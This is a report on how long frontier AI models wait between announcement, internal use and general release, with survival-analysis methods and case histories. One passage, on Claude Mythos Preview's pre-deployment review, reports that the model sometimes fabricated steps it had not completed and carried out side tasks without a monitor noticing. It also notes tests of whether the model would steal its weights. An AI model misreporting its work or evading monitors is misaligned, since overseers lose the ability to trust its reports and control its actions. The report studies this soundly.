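# Modeling the lag between announcing a frontier AI model and releasing it

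## The stages before release and how waiting times are described

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system close to the limit of what any developer can build at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models, sell access to them and use them for their own engineering and research. The public usually first gets access to a model when it becomes a product, but by then its developer has often been using it for some time. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months inside the company before release.

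Two waiting times describe this period. The announcement lag is the number of days from announcement to general release. Announcement is the developer's first public statement that a specific model exists, giving its name or results. General release is the first day any member of the public in the developer's home market can use the model, free or paid, without being selected. The internal lag is the number of days from internal deployment to general release. Internal deployment starts when the developer's staff or systems first use the model for real work, beyond testing it.

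Customers and forecasters mostly care about the announcement lag, whose start and end dates are both public. The internal lag matters more for safety, because a model used inside a company can have permissions that customers' copies lack. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe an internal research system that might run code on company servers and modify production systems, which an external chatbot cannot do.

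### From training to general release

Pretraining on very large amounts of text and other data gives the model its general abilities, and post-training then shapes its behaviour, usually into that of an assistant. The developer saves working copies during training, called snapshots or checkpoints, and training ends when the developer chooses a final one. Staff may then start using the model in their own work, which is called internal deployment. Outside testers, such as government institutes and specialist firms, check it for dangerous abilities. The developer announces the model, often with a system card, a long document that reports test results and known risks. During limited access, only organisations or people selected by the developer or a government can use the model, and general release comes last.

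The gap between testing a model and using it may be only a day. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely, it limited the first deployable version to a small testing group for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen checks for misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to what the developer intends. The model's system card gives 24 February 2026 as the start of internal use, so the internal deployment stage excludes the day of tests. The 24-hour hold was new, as Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as it judged a snapshot ready from evaluations during training.

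Researchers disagree about what internal deployment covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, defined it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use much the same wording, and separate internal deployment from development, in which engineers build tools that are not yet operational. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". They would apply the term to any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. They call models that outsiders cannot use "unreleased". The dispute should have little effect on measuring a lag, because the first day of internal use will usually be the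 same under either definition. Under the broader one, internal deployment continues after general release, and the internal lag covers only the period before it.

Developers need not follow the stages in this order. Internal use can begin before training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use "throughout late-stage training". Limited access can also come before announcement. In March 2026, after an accidental leak, Anthropic acknowledged that it was testing a new model with early-access customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). In 2023, outsiders unknowingly used OpenAI's GPT-4 before it was announced. Just after the announcement, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search had been running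 on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

Stages can also happen on the same day. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and opened it to a small group of trusted partners at the same time, with general release to follow "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* attributes the limited start to a request from the US government. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order that same month for a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before broader release. If developers take part, outside testing will more often have a recordable start date.

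Some models are never released to the public. Pistillo points out that a developer's exclusive use of a system can be temporary or last for the system's whole lifetime. Stix and colleagues mention TestGen-LLM, a coding system that Meta deployed only internally, for Facebook and Instagram. Developers can also publicize a model's results well before releasing it. OpenAI announced in 2025 that one of its models had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Delaney and Acharya noted that August that the model's release was still months away.

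### Rules for fixing the dates

Existing data do not settle which dates to use. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of more than 3,700 models with a single date field, for "the publication, announcement, or release date". A lag cannot be calculated from one date. Where the day is unknown, Epoch AI enters the 15th of the month, which can be off by about two weeks. Where the month is also unknown, it enters 1 July, which can be off by about six months. These errors are harmless when studying decades of growth in computing power but too large when studying lags of a few weeks, so anyone measuring those lags has to go back to the original documents and apply fixed rules.

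The rules must first define what counts as one model. Charnock and colleagues observe that internal systems can change continuously through further training and redeployment, while public products generally do not. A workable rule treats all snapshots from the training run that led to the product as one model and starts the internal clock on the first day staff used any of them for real work. If the developer gives only a period, such as late-stage training, the record includes both the earliest and latest possible days. This rule gives the longest defensible internal lag, but the copy that staff first used may differ a good deal from the one released. For example, Anthropic changed the training of Mythos Preview several times after early internal versions misbehaved.

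Models that share an underlying model but have different names are harder to classify. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. It described them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. Since the underlying model is the same, the release of Fable 5 counts as general release for both, with a note that the public version is restricted.

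Mythos Preview, the model from February, is a different case because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to that model's users as an upgrade, and a successor's release does not end the wait for the model it replaces. One could also measure the wait for a level of capability. Anthropic had said it hoped to bring "Mythos-level capabilities" to all users in time, and by that measure the wait that began with Mythos Preview ended with Fable 5. Both measurements are legitimate, but mixing them in one dataset would make its averages meaningless. This report measures both of its lags by model.

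Prediction markets have already had to define general release, since their payouts depend on the definition. Under Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* contract terms, a closed beta does not count, but release to only some paying members does. Under Polymarket's terms for GPT-5.6, as Orrery reproduces them, an open beta or an open, rolling waiting list counts, but no form of private access does. The release of GPT-5.7 or a smaller variant also counts as the release of GPT-5.6, which suits a bet on a company's progress but not the measurement of one model's lag.

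General release in the sense of "any member of the public, unselected" is stricter than either set of terms:

- A waiting list counts once joining it gives access more or less at once. Bing reached that point in March 2023, when users still had to sign up but, as Fortune put it, the wait had fallen to "virtually no time".
- A paid tier counts from the first day on which anyone can buy it, whatever the price. Fable 5 was open to all customers of Anthropic's programming interface on launch day, while subscribers had it included only until 22 June and needed extra credits after that. Its general release is launch day.
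- A phased rollout counts from its first phase if anyone can buy a way in, and from the phase that admits everyone if the company picks who goes first. Access for a random tenth of subscribers would satisfy Kalshi's terms and fail this rule.
- A later interruption does not restart the clock. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after launch and then restored it, and the first date stands.

Developers often release a model in some countries before others. The release date here is the date in the developer's home market, which is the United States for OpenAI and China for DeepSeek. A worldwide date would depend on the regulations, languages and sales plans of every other market as well as the developer's readiness.

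A model counts as announced once its developer has confirmed that specific model by name or by results. A leak alone does not count, but a spokesperson's confirmation of it can. Mythos Preview therefore has two possible announcement dates, Anthropic's acknowledgement in March 2026 and the formal launch in April, and a careful record would include both.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. In a non-leap year, a developer starts using a snapshot of its model, Heron, on its own code on 1 January, ends training on 1 February and announces the model with test results on 1 March.

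| Day taken as the end | What happens that day | Announcement lag (days) | Internal lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Selected companies get access | 31 | 90 |
| 1 May | A waiting list opens; the wait is several weeks | 61 | 120 |
| 1 June | Anyone in the home market can subscribe and use it | 92 | 151 |
| 1 July | A free version opens | 122 | 181 |
| 1 August | The model opens abroad | 153 | 212 |

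By the rules above, Heron's general release is 1 June, its announcement lag is 92 days and its internal lag is 151 days. Under Polymarket's terms, the announcement lag would be 61 days. The announcement lag varies fivefold across the table, even though the developer's actions are the same throughout. Counting the internal lag from the final snapshot on 1 February, instead of from the first snapshot in use, would also shorten it from 151 days to 120.

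### Survival, density and hazard

Heron has one announcement lag, but lags vary across a group of models. Expectations for a model still awaiting release depend on how those lags are distributed. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, describes the distribution with three linked functions. In what follows, T denotes a lag in days.

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that T is greater than t, in other words that a model is still unreleased after t days. The density, f(t), gives the share of all models in the group that come out per day around day t. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of release among the models still waiting:

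h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Suppose 100 models are announced, 40 are still unreleased after 90 days, and one comes out the next day. The density is 1/100, or 0.01 per day, while the hazard is 1/40, or 0.025 per day. Someone still waiting for a particular model on day 90 needs the hazard, because that model can't be one of the 60 already released.

The hazard also determines the whole survival function. The density is the speed at which S(t) falls, so f(t) = −dS(t)/dt, and dividing by S(t) gives h(t) = −d ln S(t)/dt. Adding this up from day 0, when every model is waiting and S(0) = 1, gives

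S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If a model has already waited t days, the chance that it is released within the next s days is 1 − S(t+s)/S(t). This chance depends only on the hazard between day t and day t+s, because the hazard before day t cancels in the ratio.

Three hypothetical hazards illustrate this for a model still unreleased after three months. Under each, 41% of models are unreleased at day 90, so an observer who checked only on that day could not tell the hazards apart.

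| Hazard per day | Chance of release in the first 30 days | Still unreleased at day 90 | Chance of release in the next 30 days, if unreleased at day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.01 | 26% | 41% | 26% |
| Rising: t/4500 | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| Falling: 0.005 × √(90/t) | 41% | 41% | 13% |

If the hazard is constant, a model announced three months ago is as likely to come out in the coming month as it was in the first month after the announcement. If the hazard rises, release becomes more likely the longer the wait has lasted, as one would expect if developers work through a list of fixes and tests that takes each of them roughly the same time. If the hazard falls, release becomes less likely as the wait goes on, and a model that has not come out after three months will probably not come out in the fourth.

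The average hazard can fall over time even if waiting doesn't make any individual model less likely to be released. For example, half of all models might have a constant hazard of 0.02 per day and the other half a constant 0.002, perhaps because their developers regard them as too dangerous to sell. The average hazard would start at 0.011. By day 90, most of the fast half would have been released, so the remaining models would come mainly from the slow half and their average hazard would be about 0.005. With few cases and little knowledge of developers' intentions, it may not be possible to distinguish this sorting from a decline in individual models' hazards.

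Many models, including Fable 5, are released on the day they are announced, and a smooth density cannot represent this cluster of lags at exactly zero. The usual remedy is to treat same-day releases separately. If a share p of models comes out on the day of announcement, the survival function starts at 1 − p instead of 1, and the hazard describes only the remaining models. Without this step, the same-day releases would make the forecast wait too short for a model that its developer has announced but held back.

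### Lags that are only partly known

If someone collects data on 15 April, when Heron is with selected companies and nobody outside knows when it will go on sale, they know only that its announcement lag is longer than 45 days. Statisticians call a lag censored when it is known only to exceed some value because the model was still unreleased when last observed. Leaving Heron out would bias the data towards quick releases, since slow models are the most likely to be waiting on any given day. Recording its lag as 45 days would also make releases look quicker than they are. Heron should instead be used as evidence about S(45), the probability of a wait longer than 45 days.

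The internal lag has a worse problem. Suppose Heron's developer first mentions the internal use in a system card published on 1 June, at general release. On 15 April the model had been in internal use for 104 days, but an outside researcher had no start date to enter. This is called right truncation, because a case enters the data only once the model is released. A censored model appears in the data with an incomplete lag, whereas a truncated one is missing entirely, and the researcher cannot count how many are missing. A list of internal lags compiled from the system cards of released models will therefore understate the typical lag, especially for recent models, because those with long lags have not been released yet.

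Better disclosure would turn truncated cases into censored ones, which are much easier to handle. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview that gave the date of first internal use, even though it was not making the model generally available. Such disclosures are rare, and current proposals would not make them routine. Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers to disclose how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but left both off their list because they gave higher priority to information about the models' tasks, autonomy and monitoring.

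Suppose the developer cancels Heron on 1 May because a better model is ready. The cancellation is a competing event, an outcome that prevents general release. It differs from censoring because a censored model may still be released, although in both cases the record shows only a wait without a release, here 61 days. An analyst who codes the cancellation as censoring estimates how long models would take to be released if developers never cancelled any. That estimate may be reasonable for studying the speed of testing, but it is too optimistic as a forecast. If developers cancel one model in five, the survival function levels off at 0.2 instead of falling to zero.

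## The record from announcement to general release

Nine well-known models were not open to the public when their developers announced them. Eight later reached general release. The ninth, Claude Mythos Preview, has not done so under its own name, so its lag is censored.

| Model | Announced | Limited access | General release | Lag (days) | Developer's stated reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
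| GPT-2 (full size) | 14 Feb 2019 | May 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 | 264 | Fear of misuse, such as fake news and spam |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 11 June 2020 | 18 Nov 2021 | 539 | Controlling misuse while building safeguards |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 Apr 2022 | 6 Apr 2022 | 28 Sept 2022 | 175 | Learning from early users, improving filters |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 6 Dec 2023 | Day not published | 8 Feb 2024 | 64 | Safety checks and further fine-tuning |
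| Sora | 15 Feb 2024 | 15 Feb 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 | Safety testing and outside feedback |
| o3 | 20 Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 | Safety testing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mar 2026 | By Mar 2026 | None | Over 240 by 5 Dec 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | By 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 | Request from the US government |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 Aug 2026 | 3 Sept 2026 | 4 Sept 2026 | 28 | Stronger protection against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model |

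Two of these lags depend on whether specialised products count as releases. From July 2020, paying players of the text game AI Dungeon could use a version of GPT-3, but only inside the game. From 2 February 2025, OpenAI's research tool Deep Research ran on a version of o3, ten weeks before customers could choose o3 for other work. The dates above are when people could first use each model for general purposes. Counting the specialised products instead would cut GPT-3's lag to about seven weeks and o3's to 44 days.

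### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people, and automating the production of abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, its dataset and its training code.

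The company knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, but gave no date for releasing the full model.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, putting out a family of models gradually, from small to large. It released the second-smallest of four versions and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. It argued that the version it released carried much less risk than the full model and that many others could already train something similar. OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them to 124, 355 and 774 million, so someone compiling release dates could mistake the three models for six.

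The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI also reported reasons for caution. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Software for detecting machine-written text was right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. The company still planned to release the full model within a few months, unless misuse of the August version or research by its partners persuaded it not to.

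Neither did. The full model came out on 5 November, the date given by The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). With it, OpenAI reported five findings:

- People found the output convincing. They gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one. The small last step made OpenAI more willing to release.
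- Extremists could adapt the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions that produced propaganda for four ideologies.
- Detection remained hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.
- The field needed standards for studying bias in language models.

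The evidence on misuse came mostly from watching public forums. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that talk of misusing GPT-2 had declined by mid-May, and that the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. They also warned that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. Their results are equally consistent with the delay having given people time to prepare and with the model never having been very dangerous. Researchers had split along similar lines from the start, with some calling the original decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

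Risk explains only part of the 264 days. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. The last few weeks of delay therefore reflect OpenAI's schedule more than the time needed for safety work.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard time frame for staged releases, though it estimated that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer can also lose control of the timing. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022. Twelve days later, someone leaked the model's weights, the files needed to run it.

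### From GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra

With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and let outsiders send requests to the model on its own servers, where it could cut off anyone who misused it. Developers had to apply for access until OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, 525 days after the private test began. OpenAI credited the change to better safeguards, such as a content filter and models trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 has the longest completed lag in the table, although thousands of developers were using it well before the waiting list ended.

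OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2, its text-to-image model, in steps. A small group of users got it on the day of the announcement in April 2022. In July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waiting list, and in September it removed the list, 175 days after the announcement. Counting the July invitations as general release would shorten the lag to 105 days, but people still had to wait for an invitation then.

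Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 had a shorter and more predictable wait. Google announced it in December 2023 as the largest of three models and said it would arrive early in the new year, after outside testing and further refinement. It went on sale through a monthly subscription 64 days after the announcement. The middle model, Gemini Pro, was already running in Google's public chatbot on announcement day, so the lag in a dataset with a single row for "Gemini" could be either zero or two months, depending on which model the row described.

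By the dates in the table, GPT-3, DALL-E 2, Gemini Ultra, Sora and o3 were all initially withheld from public use altogether, while GPT-2's smallest version was public from the first day. This contradicts the blogger thezvi's claim in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos Preview was the first model other than GPT-2 to be withheld in this way. His comparison of the developers' reasons is more accurate. OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 out of a general worry about what such a model might do, whereas Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could discover serious flaws in widely used software.

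### Sora and o3, shown months before the product

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, a model that generates video from text, with demonstration clips up to a minute long. It gave access to safety testers and some artists, designers and filmmakers. OpenAI said it was sharing the research early to get outside feedback and show the public what was coming, but it did not offer a release date.

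Subscribers in the United States got access to Sora Turbo 298 days later, on 9 December, but high demand led OpenAI to stop accepting new sign-ups within hours. OpenAI described Sora Turbo as much faster than the February model, and it produced clips of up to 20 seconds. The table treats it as Sora because OpenAI presented it as a new version of the same system. If it came from a separate training run, the model demonstrated in February never reached the public, and its row should look more like that of Mythos Preview.

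The same difficulty arises with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI presented o3's test results on 20 December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, expected to release a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full model shortly after. OpenAI released o3-mini on time, but on 12 February Altman announced that the company would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision on 4 April, and o3 came out on 16 April.

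For seven weeks, the best available information was that a competing event would prevent o3's release. A forecaster who closed the case in February would have recorded o3 as cancelled. Ignoring Altman's statement would have led to the right forecast, but only by luck.

The released o3 also scored lower on a test of abstract reasoning than the one OpenAI had demonstrated. In December the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. The version released in April scored 53% at its medium setting. The foundation reported that OpenAI had confirmed this was a different model, smaller in computing terms and tuned for use in products.

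In both cases the announcement showed what OpenAI could do in a laboratory with few limits on cost. OpenAI then needed further development to make something millions of people could afford to run, and the announcement lag includes that work as well as any safety testing. How much time each took cannot be determined from the dates alone.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The two most recent delays that ended in release lasted weeks. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released it generally on 9 July. At the time of the announcement, about 20 companies approved by the government could use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Limited access had probably begun well before then, though. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes the head of one software company as having tested the model "for months".

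OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra four weeks before anyone could buy it. The announcement date is 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) named Astra as an upcoming model. It disclosed that, after recent tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The same day, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

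On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. The company had spent several weeks delaying parts of its development and release while it tested stronger protections, and it now considered them sufficient. The rollout that followed took days:

- **3 September.** OpenAI launched the model under its full name, but only for selected organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identified them as members of the company's Daybreak Access programme. That day's entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) described Astra as "not yet generally available".
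- **4 September.** Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model was reaching Business customers and subscribers to the Pro plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Later that day, by the account in Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*, an OpenAI manager wrote that it had reached the cheaper Plus plan too.
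- **The following week.** OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers, described the model as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex (its coding tool) and the company's programming interface.

Anyone could subscribe from 4 September to a plan that included Astra, so that is the general release date. The rollout within each plan was gradual, and some subscribers waited longer. Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI promised paying users extra usage for every day they went without the model. If general release means the day every subscriber to an eligible plan had access, it came later, probably within the next week or so.

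Astra's lag is therefore 28 days from the first announcement, or one day from the formal launch. Someone searching a news archive for "GPT-6 Astra" would arrive at the one-day figure, because the August post used only the name "Astra".

The launch was also partial, which a single release date does not show. Plus subscribers could use Astra for long tasks and for coding, but not in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Safety explains some of this staging, but a spokesperson also cited a shortage of computing capacity, describing Astra as a very large model.

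### Flagships released on the day of announcement

These ten flagship models, from four developers, had an announcement lag of zero.

| Model | Developer | Announced and released |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 |
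| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 |

Some of these zero-day lags are debatable. GPT-4o could handle text and images on its first day, but most subscribers waited months for the spoken conversation that OpenAI had demonstrated at the launch. Altman also named GPT-5 publicly in February 2025, but this report does not count that as an announcement because he was describing a planned product, and a planned model may not exist yet. Counting it would give GPT-5 a lag of 176 days.

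Developers often release smaller models with even less notice. In the five weeks from 22 September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and began rolling each one out to paying customers the day its entry appeared in the release notes.

A list of famous delays would leave out models released on the day they were announced, even if nine in ten flagships came out that way. People remember GPT-2 and Sora partly because they had to wait for them, so a list drawn from memory or press coverage selects models by the lag it is meant to measure.

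Such a list also favours the longest delays. Journalists had 539 days to write about GPT-3 as a model most people could not use, but only 13 for GPT-5.6. The eight completed delays in the table average 187 days and total 1,498. Picking one of those 1,498 days at random and taking the full delay of the model it belongs to gives an average of 333 days, because more than a third of the days belong to GPT-3. The calculation is illustrative, but anyone who learns about delays from the news samples them in roughly this way.

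The median changes completely when the same-day releases are included:

| Models included | Number | Median lag (days) | Range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed models that reached general release | 8 | 146 | 13 to 539 |
| The same, plus Mythos Preview | 9 | 175 | 13 to at least 539 |
| Delayed and same-day models that reached general release | 18 | 0 | 0 to 539 |
| All of these, plus Mythos Preview | 19 | 0 | 0 to at least 539 |

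Mythos Preview can be included in the median even though its lag has not ended. Its lag already exceeds 175 days, so the middle value of the nine will stay the same however long the lag becomes. Dating Astra from its formal launch would lower the minimum to one day and leave every median unchanged. Including the specialised products AI Dungeon and Deep Research would have a much larger effect, cutting the first median from 146 days to about two months.

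The median of zero depends on how many same-day releases the comparison group happens to contain, so it is not a sound estimate for flagship models in general. If the group had eight same-day releases instead of ten, the median of the full set would be 13 days. Moving GPT-5 to the delayed group would have the same effect. A sound estimate of the share released on the day of announcement would need every flagship from a fixed set of developers over a fixed period, chosen without regard to how long each model took to reach release.

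The delayed group is also incomplete. In April 2024, Meta published early results for a model with more than 400 billion parameters that was still in training. Ninety-six days later, it released the finished model, Llama 3.1 405B. Few people remember this as a delay, perhaps because Meta released two smaller models the same day as the early results.

Same-day releases still matter to a forecast made before a developer has announced anything. Once the developer has announced a model without releasing it that day, only the delayed cases are relevant.

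### Whether the lag is getting shorter

The delays appear to have shrunk. The first three in the table lasted between 175 and 539 days, and the two OpenAI delays of 2026 lasted 13 and 28 days. For the eight released models, the rank correlation between order of announcement and length of delay is −0.74, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. This is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

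Adding Mythos Preview weakens the correlation to between −0.47 and −0.68, depending on how long its wait eventually becomes. With nine cases, the correlation would need to reach about −0.70 to be statistically significant. These figures are again only illustrations, because tests of this kind assume a random sample and these models were hand-picked.

Recent lags look short partly because models with longer lags have not been released yet. If a model was announced in August 2026 and released by early December, its lag was at most about four months.

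The products released also differed, with general release meaning downloadable weights for GPT-2, an open API for GPT-3 and a paid video service for Sora. A company with hundreds of millions of users and an established subscription can start selling a new language model much faster than OpenAI could in 2020, when it was building its first commercial product. That would shorten the lag even if safety testing took just as long.

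Developers released some flagship models on the day they announced them in every year from 2023 to 2026, so same-day release is not a recent habit. Long waits still occur, since Mythos Preview has already gone longer without general release than DALL-E 2 did.

A shorter announcement lag may also mean only that developers announce later. OpenAI published GPT-3's results two weeks before any outside developer could apply to use it. By the time it announced GPT-5.6, it had been showing the model to the government for a month, and at least one outside tester had used it for longer. The public then waited 13 days for a model that had existed for months. We would need to know when OpenAI's staff began using it to judge whether the whole process had become faster.

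## The record from internal use to general release

Developers publish a model's release date but seldom the date their own staff started using it, so anyone estimating the internal lag usually has to count from some other event. The table below labels each starting date by its source. "Stated" means the developer gave the date of first internal use, "inferred" means outsiders worked from another event, such as the end of training, and "press" means journalists reported the work before the developer did.

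| Model | Starting point | General release | Lag | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days | Inferred |
| o1 | First reports of Q*, November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | Press |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, early 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Inferred |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Training, early 2024 | October 2024 | 6 to 9 months | Inferred |
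| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | None | Over 284 days by 5 December 2026 | Stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal use, some time before 3 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Unknown | None |

Only Anthropic stated when internal use began, and its model has never reached general release. None of these cases therefore has both a reliable start date for internal use and a release date.

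### Lags counted from training

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Pretraining ended in August 2022, between 195 and 225 days before release. The lag between internal use and release was probably shorter, because OpenAI still had to post-train GPT-4 into an assistant before most of its staff would have found it useful. At launch the company said staff had been using GPT-4 for work such as programming and customer support, but did not say since when. Microsoft's Bing was running on the model five weeks before launch, so a usable version existed by early February 2023. The internal lag was therefore probably between five weeks and seven months.

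The ten-month figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is based on weaker evidence. In November 2023 journalists reported on an OpenAI project called Q*. Buck and Anders treat Q* as o1 and conclude that OpenAI kept the model secret for ten months. But Q* may have been an early experiment with the method. If so, the training run that led to o1 began later, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when. The end date is also uncertain, because OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December.

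For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only clue is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the model had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, one about seven months before the remark and the other about three months before. Amodei did not specify which version he meant, so the gap between training and release could be about two to five months for the first or six to nine for the second. He may also have been describing a three-month training run that ended nine months before he wrote, in which case the gap was about two months for the first version or six for the second. He did not say when Anthropic's staff started using the model.

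All these estimates count from events that probably came before internal use, so they are more likely to be too long than too short. The choice of models also skews them toward long waits, because Buck and Anders picked GPT-4 and o1 as the big examples of insiders knowing about a new capability long before everyone else. Buck and Anders think AI companies now tend to release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation.

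Buck also guessed that access to one company's private information would be about as useful for safety work as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff Buck asked gave a similar median. The estimate covers far more than unreleased models, including safety methods and how companies make decisions, but it leaves out whatever already reaches well-connected outsiders as rumour. It suggests that the typical information gap was a matter of months, but it doesn't show when internal use of any particular model began.

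### Claude Mythos Preview from February to June 2026

Anthropic left a much better record for Mythos Preview. Early in training, the company saw signs that the model would be very capable, and it worried about the damage the model could do inside the company's systems. It therefore held the 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the reviewers replayed a week of staff requests to internal coding agents. Security specialists also tested whether the model would steal its own weights or the company's cryptographic keys.

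The model refused to steal either, even under pressure, and the reviewers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. But they found that it sometimes fabricated steps it had not completed, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out side tasks without a monitor noticing. Research leaders considered the findings and lifted the block.

An early version first became available to staff on 24 February 2026. Training was still going on, so a lag counted from the final version would be shorter. The review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model for long tasks. Anthropic attributed this partly to the short review window, which encouraged reviewers to look for the most blatant failures, and partly to the small number of testers.

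Outside readers noticed that on 24 February, the same day it deployed Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models and a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy requires such a report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6. Whether Mythos Preview should have been included depends on what Anthropic had already concluded about the model and on whether the report or the internal deployment came first that day, which the date alone doesn't show.

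In March, Anthropic acknowledged that early-access customers were testing the model. It later reported that a small pilot with outside partners had produced no serious alignment-related incidents. On 7 April it published the system card and announced access for selected organisations that maintain important software, provided they used the model only for cybersecurity. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model from everyone else.

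On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of a new model, so neither is a renamed Mythos Preview.

| Event taken as the end of the wait | Date | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
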